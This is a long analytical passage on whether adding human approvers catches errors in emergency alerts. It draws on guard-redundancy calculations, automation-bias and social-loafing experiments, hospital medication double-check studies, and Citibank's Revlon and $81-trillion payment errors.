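Sagan illustrated social shirking with a calculation whose assumptions appear in a reply by Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. A guard working alone is 75 per cent effective. Each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard, so two guards are 60 per cent effective each, three are 45 per cent effective, and six are completely ineffective. The guards otherwise fail independently, and one success is enough for the whole force to succeed. With *n* guards, its effectiveness is:

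1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, where *e* = 0.75 − 0.15(*n* − 1)

Bunn found it more plausible that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95, so effectiveness falls but never reaches zero. The table shows these versions recalculated and Sagan's subtraction applied to the illustrative approvers, who each catch 60 per cent of contradictions when working alone.

| People | Guards, minus 15 points each time | Guards, times 0.85 each time | Guards, times 0.95 each time | Approvers, minus 15 points each time |
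|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 86.9% | 91.7% | 69.8% |
| 3 | 83.4% | 90.4% | 96.6% | 65.7% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 91.5% | 98.4% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 55.6% | 91.7% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 91.2% | 99.5% | 0% |

Under Sagan's assumptions, two guards are the best number, and three are slightly worse. Cymek and colleagues summarise the calculation as showing that crews of two or three do better than a single person and larger crews do worse. On Sagan's figures, however, four guards are still marginally better than one, and the force becomes worse than a lone guard only at five.

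That turning point depends heavily on the assumptions, so agencies should not treat "three is the limit" as a finding. If the same 15 per cent is taken as a proportion of each guard's effectiveness, the best number is five, and the force does not become less effective than a lone guard until it has fourteen members. If the loss is 5 per cent, six guards are almost certain to succeed. Under Sagan's subtraction, four approvers who start at 60 per cent do worse than one.

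Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data on how these effects vary with the size of a guard force. He also noted that adding guards could make each one more effective, because guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, while those who expect to win are more likely to stay. This argument is less relevant to approvers, who can object to a sentence on their own. Some of his other reasons for a decline apply better. For example, if an agency adds approvals without adding staff, the same people must read more drafts and may be more tired when they do.

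Sagan's critics also questioned whether guards are redundant at all. Apostolakis, cited by Ghaffarzadegan, objected that one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. Approvers fit the redundancy model better, because any one of them can stop a message. Sagan accepted that more guards might improve security and did not recommend against hiring them. His argument shows that an organisation can't assume a benefit just because more people are involved.

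### How much effort approvers can afford to lose

There is a strong case for adding an approver as long as everyone keeps trying. Each one multiplies the joint miss rate by *a* + (1 − *a*)*N*, which is less than 1 unless dependence is complete or the new approver would catch nothing alone. Even at high dependence, a fourth approver lowers the joint miss rate from 19.6 to 13.7 per cent. But four highly dependent approvers are only slightly better than two independent ones, who miss 16 per cent.

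Adding an approver can do harm if the earlier approvers put in less effort. Two independent approvers do no better than one if each one's detection rate drops from 60 to about 37 per cent. At high dependence, a drop to about 47.5 per cent is enough to cancel the benefit.

Losses of that size are realistic. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared a monitoring task found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. The same proportional loss would reduce each approver's detection rate from 60 to 45 per cent. Two independent approvers would together still catch about 70 per cent of visible contradictions. Two highly dependent approvers would catch about 57 per cent, less than the 60 per cent caught by one approver who knew nobody else was checking.

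## Experiments with two people checking one machine

When psychologists tested whether two people catch more of a machine's errors than one, crews of two in a simulated cockpit made about as many errors as people working alone. In later experiments in Berlin, people who shared the job of watching a machine checked it less often than people who did it alone. Pairs did better when two people inspected the same items one after the other, even in an experiment where the second person put in much less effort.

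### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

An approver can make both omission and commission errors. Suppose alerting software scans a draft and raises no warning, although the text contains the word "exercise" and the status is Actual. An approver who therefore assumes the draft is fine makes an omission error. If the software suggests the response type Evacuate for a text that tells people to shelter, an approver who accepts the suggestion makes a commission error.

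*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Skitka, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

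Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for participants without it. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, even though the gauges or the map contradicted them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Participants with the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An agency that introduces drafting software could similarly have fewer faulty drafts but be less likely to catch the faults that remain.

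Participants depended on the aid and made these errors even though they underestimated its reliability. They estimated that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Those who felt that it let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

The commission errors resemble a mistake an approver might make, because the evidence contradicting the instruction was on the same screen. But the students had only seconds to respond while also steering, and an approver usually has longer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can overlook a visible conflict with a machine's advice than it is of how often approvers would.

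### Crews and solo performers

Skitka's report also describes an experiment with crews, which appears to be the one Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Of 144 students, 48 flew the simulation alone and 96 in pairs. One member of each pair acted as pilot, steering and pressing all the buttons. The other helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The monitoring aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

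Across all conditions, crews and individuals averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six each, or 31 and 54 per cent. A second crew member made no significant difference to either. If two people had made errors independently at those rates, crews would have missed only about 10 per cent of the unannounced events and followed about 29 per cent of the wrong instructions. Differences that large would probably have shown up with 48 crews and 48 individuals, so crew members must have tended to fail on the same events.

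The way the crews divided the work may explain part of this dependence. A co-pilot who noticed a wrong instruction could not cancel it and had to speak up before the pilot pressed the button. Under layered sign-off, each approver can withhold consent, so a second approver could add more than a co-pilot did. The experiment is closer to an office where two people look at one screen and one of them operates it.

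The experimenters also tried to reduce the errors through training. They told one group that it could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group that it must do so. They told a third group that it must verify every instruction, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Of the six wrong instructions, the first group followed an average of 3.84, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. The third group did significantly better than the other two, but it still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions.

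None of the training reduced omission errors. This may be because people can check a wrong instruction but have no cue to look for an unannounced event. Showing half of the participants the word "Verify" with every instruction made no difference to either kind of error. A rule that approvers "must check the settings", or a reminder on the approval screen, could be just as ineffective.

#### Professional pilots

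Skitka reports that automation bias also remained a problem for crews of pilots in a parallel simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center, so professional experience does not remove the bias. Later reviews cite a 2001 study of aircrews, probably this simulation, as evidence that crews are no better than individuals. But the simulation had no pilots working alone for comparison, so this evidence is weaker than the students' results.

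In another study of pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making them accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Careful pilots may simply be more inclined to feel accountable, so this does not show that an agency can make people more careful by having them sign for a message.

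The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been there. If approvers have similar false memories, one may sincerely recall seeing the right setting without ever having looked at it. An investigation of a faulty alert would need a record of what was on the screen.

### People who share a monitoring task check less

The experiments with students and crews measured errors but not how often people looked at the gauges. Crew members might have checked less because they had a partner, which would be social loafing, or they might have checked as usual and failed to act. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin designed a task to distinguish between these explanations.

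Participants ran a simulated control room in a chemical plant. They calculated how much of each chemical to order and exchanged coolant by opening and closing valves in the right sequence. They also monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action, such as lowering the temperature. To verify a diagnosis, participants had to click on the relevant readings, so the computer could count every check.

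Cymek and colleagues summarise two early experiments, by Domeinski and colleagues in 2007 and by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel in 2013. People who believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same automation checked it significantly less often than people working alone, and were more likely to miss its failures. Neither experiment compared a pair's combined performance with an individual's, which would have been difficult because people working alone already performed close to the maximum.

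Cymek and colleagues compared people working alone with people working in pairs, using 36 participants, nearly all of them students. Those in pairs did two of the tasks alone but shared the monitoring with a partner, who sat at the next workstation behind a partition. They knew that only the team's performance would count and that a catch by either partner would be credited to both. The automation made 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes, and fully checking each one required two readings.

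People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, or 78 per cent, while people with a partner each checked 85, or 59 per cent. Counting every diagnosis that either partner checked, pairs together checked 125, or 87 per cent, but the difference between pairs and individuals was not statistically significant. If the groups were equal in size, there were only nine pairs, too few to rule out a useful gain.

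The pairs lost most of the expected gain because each partner checked less, not because they wasted effort checking the same diagnoses. If two people had each checked 78 per cent of diagnoses, chosen independently, they would together have covered about 95 per cent. At 59 per cent each, they would have covered about 83 per cent, slightly less than the pairs actually did.

The gap also widened during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more often and people with a partner checked slightly less. The automation never failed, which might have led everyone to check less, but only those with a partner did. Both groups reported similar motivation, so asking approvers whether they try as hard alongside a colleague may not reveal a loss of effort.

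#### The effect of expecting feedback

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, the automation did fail, and the 25 per cent drop in detection occurred in pairs who believed that only the team's performance would be evaluated. Even together, these pairs found no more failures than people working alone. Other pairs expected individual feedback after the experiment. Their members each checked the automation about as often as people working alone and found about as many failures, and together they outperformed individuals.

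Even if each person finds 25 per cent fewer failures with a partner than alone, a pair can still find more than one person working alone. If partners miss failures independently, the loss exactly cancels the benefit of a partner when someone working alone would find about 89 per cent of failures. Each partner would then find about 67 per cent, and the two together would find about 89 per cent. If individuals found less than that and pairs did only as well, the partners must also have tended to miss the same failures.

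The feedback result is encouraging because expecting feedback was enough to restore participants' effort. It also fits the usual explanation of social loafing, that people try less hard when nobody can identify or evaluate what they contributed. But an agency that does not track its faulty alerts cannot give individual feedback, because it does not know what each approver missed.

The pilots were professionals, and making them accountable did not significantly change how they performed, which is a reason for caution. Feedback on how many failures a person has found is more specific than a general demand for accountability. This might explain why the two results differed, but the studies also used different tasks and participants.

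### Checks made one after the other

In the control room, both partners watched the automation at the same time, but approvers may also read a draft in sequence.

In a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs that resembled this situation, people checked a document for errors. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports that the second person spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already checked the document. This did not happen when the first checker was less reliable. A second approver may therefore be less careful when the first is a highly trusted colleague.

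Seeing a colleague's mistakes can correct that trust. In experiments Cymek describes, people searched ultrasound images of a copper component for cracks and other flaws. Some of the second inspectors were told that the first inspector was highly experienced, and others were not. The first inspection had found only 66 per cent of the flaws, and both groups could see that it had missed some. The two groups then found similar numbers of flaws. In an alerting office, a second approver may go months without seeing a colleague miss anything, because faults are rare.

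It also matters whether the second person sees the first person's result. The second person doesn't see it in an independent check, which researchers call blinded, but does in a primed, or non-blinded, check.

Cymek and Manzey (2022) compared each kind of check with solo work in the simulated chemical plant, where participants inspected the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. With independent checks, neither person reduced their effort. With primed checks, the second person could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner. They verified far less and missed more defects than someone working alone, and they did not put the time saved into the other tasks. The first person did not reduce their effort, perhaps because a colleague would see the result.

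Pairs still checked more chemicals and found more defects than individuals in both experiments. If only the second person makes less effort, the pair keeps everything the first person found and adds whatever the second finds, unless the second person removes correct objections. In the shared monitoring task, both partners made less effort, so a pair could end up doing no better than one person. An agency can expect the same protection from a sequence of approvals only if the first approver reads as carefully as someone working alone.

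#### Searching simulated X-rays

Cymek then tested both kinds of check without other tasks to distract participants. They searched 320 grainy images, made to resemble breast X-rays, for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. One image in ten contained a target. The images were blurred until participants moved a small window over them with the mouse, which let the computer record where they searched and for how long. A coloured frame warned them when they were taking too long.

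Sixty people took part in the experiment with independent checks and 57 in the one with primed checks. Each experiment had a group that worked alone, a group of first inspectors and a group of second inspectors. The first and second inspectors' computers were not actually connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.

In the primed checks, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks correctly identified every target in the first three quarters of the session. The last quarter had no marks, although nine targets remained.

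| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, independent checks | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Targets found in the last quarter, primed checks | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| Seconds per image, primed checks | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| False marks in the whole session, primed checks | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

With independent checks, people in pairs searched as long and as widely as people working alone. Together, the pairs found significantly more targets but also made more false marks, averaging 3.0 against 1.6. With primed checks, the second inspectors spent significantly less time than the first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. Cymek therefore found no clear social loafing in either experiment. But with about 20 people in each group, only large differences were likely to show up.

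The pairs with independent checks found 71 per cent, slightly more than the roughly 64 per cent expected from two people at the solo rate, because the members of the pairs happened to do a little better individually. At their own rates of 50 and 46 per cent, two independent inspectors should have found about 73 per cent. In the formula for dependence, the difference between 73 and 71 per cent corresponds to an *a* of about 0.07, between the values for low and moderate dependence.

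That dependence is much lower than the value that fitted Panko's spreadsheet groups. In a visual search, two people can look closely at different parts of an image and so miss different targets. Readers of a short alert all see the same few sentences, so we should not assume the low value applies to approvals.

The result for primed pairs needs more caution because Cymek's second inspectors saw a scripted partner's marks, and Cymek then combined their results with those of different people. In a real sequence, the second inspector would see the first one's actual marks, including false ones and gaps. The 67 per cent suggests how much two people could find after the second has learned to trust a colleague, but it does not measure how well they would correct each other.

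The second inspectors also made far fewer false marks than people working alone. Similarly, an approver who knows that a colleague has accepted a draft might object less often, which would save time on sound messages but could let more faulty ones through. The experiment gives little sign of such extra misses, since in the last quarter second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone.

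Pairs also spent about twice as long on each image as individuals did. The experiments had no group of individuals with twice the time, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from the second person rather than the extra time. The same question arises when an agency compares one approver with two, since it could instead ask the first approver to read the message again.

Workload may explain why second inspectors reduced their effort more in the chemical plant than in the image search. An emergency officer who answers calls while reading a draft is more like the inspectors in the chemical plant. But the tasks also differed in other ways. In the plant, a partner's alert applied to the whole product, whereas in the images it marked an exact spot. Cymek recommends running the same task with and without other work to test whether workload is the reason.

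### Checking after a robot

Software can also replace the first human checker. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested this with an industrial robot arm called Panda. Forty-two students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others believed that Panda had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found.

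The robot did not inspect anything, but participants had watched it move over a tray of boards and could hear it while they worked. Its marks were correct for all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session. In the last quarter, they covered 19 of the 24 defects and left five for the participants to find.

People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, or 85 per cent, while those working after the robot found 3.3, or 66 per cent. This is an omission error, since people overlooked defects the robot had not flagged.

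The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they searched or how much of the boards they uncovered. Both said they had tried hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who followed the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If approvers do the same, a log showing that someone opened a draft and scrolled to the end after a minute would not prove that they read it attentively.

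The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. It comes from five defects, and the reported significance appears to depend on a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. With a two-sided test, the result would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for significance. Cymek and colleagues call for a larger sample and a direct measure of mental effort.

It is also unclear whether working with a robot partner caused the drop. The red marks may have drawn attention away from unmarked defects, and they could do so whether they came from a robot, a colleague or a simple program. To separate these explanations, the experiment needed another group that saw the same marks but was told nothing about a partner. Either cause would be a concern for an agency that adds automatic highlighting to its approval screen.

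A second approver could still help despite losses of this size. People who followed the robot found 22 per cent fewer of the unmarked defects than people working alone. If the second approver's detection rate fell by the same proportion, from 60 to 47 per cent, while the first approver's stayed at 60, the pair would catch about 79 per cent of visible contradictions if their misses were independent and about 69 per cent if they were highly dependent. Without the loss of effort, the figures would be 84 and 72 per cent, so dependence would lower the pair's detection rate more than the second approver's reduced effort would.

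### From gauges and images to written messages

Most of these experiments measured whether people looked in the right place at the right time, because a gauge in the red zone or the letter E needs no interpretation once someone looks at it. To notice a contradiction, people must also compare two statements, so sustained effort may help less with contradictions than it did with failures in the control room.

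The document experiment by Conte and Jacobs is the exception, and its result is similar to the chemical plant's. People who checked after a reliable colleague did less checking and missed more errors. But documents can contain many kinds of errors, and finding a spelling mistake does not require the comparison that finding a contradiction does.

Laboratory conditions may have hidden some of the loss of effort, because people tend to work harder when they know researchers are observing them. In *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023), Onnasch said she would expect a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback, and Cymek said the question needs testing with skilled workers in their usual teams. However, at least in a real emergency, an approver who knows that thousands of people will act on a warning has a stronger reason to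 check it properly than a student looking for defects in pictures, whose mistakes harm nobody.

The partners in Cymek's image search were also strangers with equal expertise, whereas approvers often know each other and may differ in rank, with one reporting to the other. A junior officer who checks after a chief may assume that the chief read carefully, and may also hesitate to object. The chief may rely on the junior officer to have dealt with the details. Neither the Berlin experiments nor the student cockpit experiments varied rank, so their estimates leave out any effect it has.

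These experiments also used no more than two people, although some alerting rules require three approvals. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. Cymek warns that adding a third inspector could bring social loafing back, and recommends testing for this before relying on a third person.

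## Double checks in hospitals and banks

When observers followed nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney, doses checked by two nurses had about as many errors as doses without a full double check. A second nurse helped in simulations with planted errors, but in the one that tested independent checks, the gain was about half what two fully independent readers should achieve. The public evidence on banks consists of single incidents. These can show how several approvers miss the same fault, but not how often this happens.

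A nurse who checks a medicine compares the prescriber's order with the label on the vial, the amount in the syringe and the patient's details, looking for any conflict between the order and what the patient is about to receive. This is similar to how an approver compares a message with its source, although nurses check objects and numbers more than sentences.

### The review of hospital studies

Koyama and colleagues searched five databases for studies of double checks on medicines. Their review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), includes 13 studies and concludes that there is insufficient evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors or less harm than single checks. Seven of the studies compared error rates. The other six recorded only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule, and none of the 13 measured harm to patients.

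The reviewers rated three studies as good, and one of them measured only whether nurses followed the rule. In another, observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital. The odds of an error were less than half as high when two nurses had checked the dose. But the researchers did not decide which doses got a double check, so the double-checked doses may have differed in other ways. The third was a simulation by Douglass and colleagues, discussed below.

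The largest trial took place on three Australian geriatric wards in 1992 and covered 129,234 doses. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) reports an error rate of 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. Using one nurse saved 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, so using two took about 20 extra hours for each error avoided. The result is uncertain because some types of error were detected only if staff reported them. Error rates also fell on all three wards during the study, including the ward that used two nurses throughout.

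Researchers in a trial of insulin injections counted errors in a way that favoured double checks. Nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while the researchers searched the medical records for errors in the single-check group. People report only some of their errors, so the double-check group would have looked better even if the second nurse had caught nothing. The apparent benefit was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for each nurse giving many injections.

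A completed double check may also leave out the step that matters. When observers watched 2,000 doses in a British children's hospital, nurses double-checked most steps at least 90 per cent of the time, but the dose calculation only 30 per cent. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with hospital staff, found that participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in a double check.

### The case for selective independent checks

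In PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that works to prevent medication errors, objected to the review. One objection, summarised in NursingCenter's *A Literature Review of Independent Double Checks* (2019), was that 10 of the 13 studies were of only poor or fair quality. ISMP also argued that both good-quality studies that measured effectiveness favoured double checks.

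Weak studies can't show that a practice fails, so ISMP's objection is fair. But Koyama and colleagues claimed only that nobody had shown that double checks work. The two sides mainly disagree about what hospitals should do in the meantime. ISMP would keep the checks for a few dangerous tasks, while the reviewers found the evidence too thin to recommend how, when or even whether hospitals should use them.

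ISMP recommends double checks in fewer situations than many hospital policies require. Its *Independent Double Checks* advises against requiring them for all high-risk medicines or all children, because staff who must do too many lack the time to do them properly. It prefers barcode scanning for confirming the drug, dose and patient, and recommends having a second person check for faults that scanning may miss, such as a wrongly programmed infusion pump.

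The same article claims that independent checks can detect up to 95 per cent of errors, which would reduce an error rate of 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The 95 per cent figure comes from studies of pharmacies. The article's table also lists detection rates of 58 per cent for a second person during anaesthesia and 33 per cent for nurses faced with a wrong dose. At 33 per cent, a 10 per cent error rate would fall only to 6.7 per cent. An agency should therefore not assume that its approvers will catch 95 per cent of errors.

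ISMP insists that double checks be independent because a colleague's words can influence the checker. A nurse who holds up a syringe and says it contains 5 units of insulin has told the checker what to find. An approver who forwards a draft with the note "looks fine to me" does much the same. In a 2016 survey that ISMP cites, however, only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential, and three-quarters preferred to check together.

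### Double checks on a children's hospital's wards

In Westbrook and colleagues (2021), trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of the Sydney hospital over 22 weeks in 2016, as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers noted each dose and how the nurses had checked it. A reviewer who did not know about the checks later compared the doses with the patients' charts to identify errors.

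The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Its policy told nurses not to share details of the medicine before or during the check, and included a flow chart of each nurse's role. But nurses made independent checks on only 36 of these doses (1.0 per cent). They made primed checks on 3,296 (92.5 per cent) and an incomplete check or none on the remaining 231 (6.5 per cent).

Westbrook and colleagues had too few independent checks to analyse separately, so they combined them with primed checks. They counted incomplete checks as single checks. The table shows the results for doses where the rule required a double check and for lower-risk medicines where nurses could choose whether to double-check.

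| Rule | Check made | Doses | Errors per 100 doses | Doses with at least one error | Doses with potentially moderate or serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double check required | Single or incomplete | 231 | 71 | 42.4% | 13.4% |
| Double check required | Double | 3,332 | 72 | 40.5% | 11.3% |
| Double check optional | Single or incomplete | 1,161 | 37 | 33.7% | 6.6% |
| Double check optional | Double | 416 | 29 | 26.2% | 7.5% |

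When the rules required a double check, doing one made no significant difference to the number of errors or their potential severity. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for 13 features of the patients, nurses and circumstances, and estimated that a double check lowered the odds of an error by 11 per cent. The margin of error ran from a 35 per cent reduction to a 21 per cent increase, so primed checks may have had a useful benefit, but it's unlikely that they were stopping most errors.

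The study counted only errors that remained when the patient received the medicine, and left out those a nurse had noticed and corrected, so it gives no detection rate. Its definition of error also included departures from manufacturers' instructions and hospital policy, which a nurse who compared only the label with the order would not notice.

The optional checks had better results. Nurses who chose to double-check had 29 per cent lower odds of an error, mostly because they gave fewer wrong doses. Nurses who ask for a check because they are unsure may pay more attention to it, and those with less than two years' experience asked most often. However, nurses also asked more often when they were not multitasking, and calmer conditions could have reduced errors too. The table shows no reduction in the share of potentially moderate or serious errors, so the checks seem to have prevented mostly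 minor ones.

A similar arrangement for alerts would let a duty officer request a second reader for an unusual draft. That could bring more attention to the drafts that need it, but it would not help with a contradiction the officer has no reason to suspect.

Each double check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, excluding the time spent finding that nurse. Across the hospital this came to about 133 nurse-hours a day, at an estimated annual cost of 2.7 million Australian dollars. Nurses were also less likely to double-check when they used the electronic medication system, which required both nurses to log on. Approvers in an alerting office may also be tempted to skip a step if each of them has to log in separately.

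Double checks can be less reliable in emergencies. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses discussed the incorrect step and accepted it. In the other 15, they either left that step out of their check or did not check at all. Better attention might have helped in the first 14 cases, but the other 15 needed a more complete check.

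### A wrong vial and a wrong dose

Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to give either insulin or midazolam, a sedative, to an adult patient in a simulation. Hospital policy required a double check for insulin but only a single check for midazolam. They planted two faults in each simulation, a vial of the wrong drug and a wrong dose for the patient's weight.

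| Planted fault | Noticed with single check (22 pairs) | Noticed with double check (21 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 12 (54%) | 21 (100%) |
| Wrong dose | 2 (9%) | 7 (33%) |

A nurse can notice the wrong vial just by comparing the name on the label with the name in the order. Both are in view, so a second look can correct a slip of attention. Noticing the wrong dose is harder because the nurse has to suspect the number, find the patient's weight, recall the right formula and repeat the calculation. If the order itself is wrong, comparing the amount in the syringe with the amount ordered won't reveal the error.

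ISMP's distinction between two sources of error helps explain the difference. An endogenous error, such as a slip in arithmetic, arises within one person, and a second person will rarely repeat it. An exogenous error comes from the surroundings, such as a confusing label, a badly designed screen or a complicated task, which can mislead the second person in the same way. The wrong dose fits the exogenous category better, because both nurses faced the same hard calculation. In an alert, a wrong county name resembles the vial, and an expiry time that someone must convert from another time zone resembles the dose.

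The simulation is also the main point of disagreement between ISMP and the reviewers. In their discussion, Koyama and colleagues say it showed no significant association, while ISMP counts it as evidence for double checks. ISMP has the better argument on the wrong vial. All ten pairs that missed it were in the single-check group, which would happen only about one time in 3,000 if the type of check made no difference. The reviewers' caution is reasonable for the wrong dose, because a gap in favour of double checks at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about one time in 18.

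However, nurses may be more careful with insulin than with midazolam, whatever the policy. The results give some reason to suspect this. If single checkers catch 54 per cent of wrong vials, two independent checkers should catch about 79 per cent, but the double-check group caught all of them. For wrong doses, the expected figure is about 17 per cent, and the group caught 33 per cent. The groups were small, but adding a second person doesn't obviously explain a larger gain than two fully independent checkers would produce. On the other hand, four of the 22 single-check pairs double-checked anyway, which would have made the difference between the groups smaller.

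Koyama and colleagues report that independent checks found both faults more often than primed checks did. Westbrook and colleagues note that when the first nurse expressed a concern, the second sometimes gave false reassurance or hurried the first nurse along. An approver can likewise drop a doubt if the next person to read the draft is confident that nothing is wrong.

### A trial of independent checks

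Neither the ward study nor the simulation settled whether independent double checks work better than single checks. A randomised simulation published in March 2026 tested this directly. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs for two hours. Each pair gave some sets of medicines under single checking and others under independent double checking, so the choice of drug could not explain the difference, although it could for insulin and midazolam.

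The nurses had 640 opportunities to detect a planted error. They detected 66.3 per cent with single checks and 77.7 per cent with independent double checks, which took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. If the two nurses' misses had been fully independent, the pair would have detected about 89 per cent. The formula for high dependence predicts 77.5 per cent, which is almost exactly the observed result. The formula also predicted the result for Panko's spreadsheet groups almost exactly.

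Some nurses also made less effort in pairs, so dependence wasn't the only cause. The loss was largest among nurses with less than five years' experience, who detected 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than as the first checker of two. Their overall detection rate was 73 per cent with single checks and 67 per cent with double checks, a difference that could be due to chance. More experienced nurses improved from 63.2 per cent with single checks to 82.5 per cent with double checks.

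In Cymek and Manzey's chemical-plant experiment, by contrast, neither person reduced their effort when checks were independent. Differences in rank may explain the contrasting results, but the trial's published summary does not establish why the junior nurses detected less.

The experienced nurses' gain shows that independent checks can be worth the time. But the junior nurses took the extra time with no measurable gain, which weakens the case for requiring the checks of everyone. The detection rates may be higher than in everyday work, as in other experiments with planted faults.

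### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Banks commonly require one person to enter a large payment and others to approve it. Citibank called its version "six-eye" approval because it involved three people. In August 2020, all three accepted settings that mistakenly sent about $894 million of the bank's own money to lenders.

Citibank handled payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. According to Midpage (2022), a legal research service, the bank meant to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Its software, Flexcube, could not easily pay the interest alone. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that staff had to enter the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal (the borrowed sum) to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed in the bank.

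The software had separate lines labelled PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, all three had to be selected to keep the principal in the bank. The person entering the payment selected only PRINCIPAL and entered the internal account beside it, so the software sent the principal to the lenders along with the interest.

The federal trial court's opinion, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), describes the three approvals. A contractor's employee in India entered the payment, a colleague there checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed setting the PRINCIPAL line was enough. The manager approved the payment with a note that the principal was going to the wash account, as the screen appeared to show.

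Citibank's written instructions listed all three fields, so the approvers could have found the fault by comparing the screen with the instructions instead of with their shared belief, which could only confirm the mistake. The mistake was what ISMP calls an exogenous error, because the label PRINCIPAL would lead almost anyone to expect that field to control the principal. The three approvers' readings were therefore almost completely dependent on one another, and a fourth approver with the same belief would probably have accepted the payment too.

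The software also displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the approvers expected to send the interest, and the warning did not give the amount. It would have looked the same for the correct payment of 7.8 million dollars as for a payment more than a hundred times larger. Staff could therefore dismiss it without ignoring evidence of an error.

Among the four kinds of inconsistency, the case falls between a conflict in the settings and a hidden fault. The screen showed the two unselected lines but not their effect. An approver who knew the rule could have caught the error from that screen, but one who didn't would have needed to see the total that was about to leave the bank.

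Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and recovered about 385 million dollars from some of the lenders. The others refused to return about 500 million dollars, and the trial court ruled in their favour in 2021. In 2022, an appeals court set aside the ruling that the lenders could keep the money, but it did not change the account of how the three approvals failed.

### The 81-trillion-dollar credit

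In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025) cites a *Financial Times* account that a payments employee missed the error, as did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next day.

This fault should have been much easier to notice than the one in the Revlon payment, because recognizing 81 trillion dollars as an impossible sum for a customer's account requires no knowledge of a particular program's rules. If the second official saw the amount, the case is strong evidence that a check can become a formality. But press accounts do not establish what was on that person's screen, so the amount may have been missing or hard to read.

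A third employee found the error 90 minutes after the bank had posted the payment, by noticing a problem with the bank's account balances (Fortune, 2025). This employee was looking at different information from the two approvers, and the error had produced an enormous imbalance in it. Because the bank had already processed the payment, the discovery was not a third approval succeeding where two had failed.

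Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later. No money left the bank, which told Lake (2025), a *Fortune* editor, that the error had not affected it or its client. A late check is valuable to a bank because the bank can reverse an entry in its own accounts. But a public alert reaches phones within moments, so an employee who notices a contradiction 90 minutes later can only help correct it.

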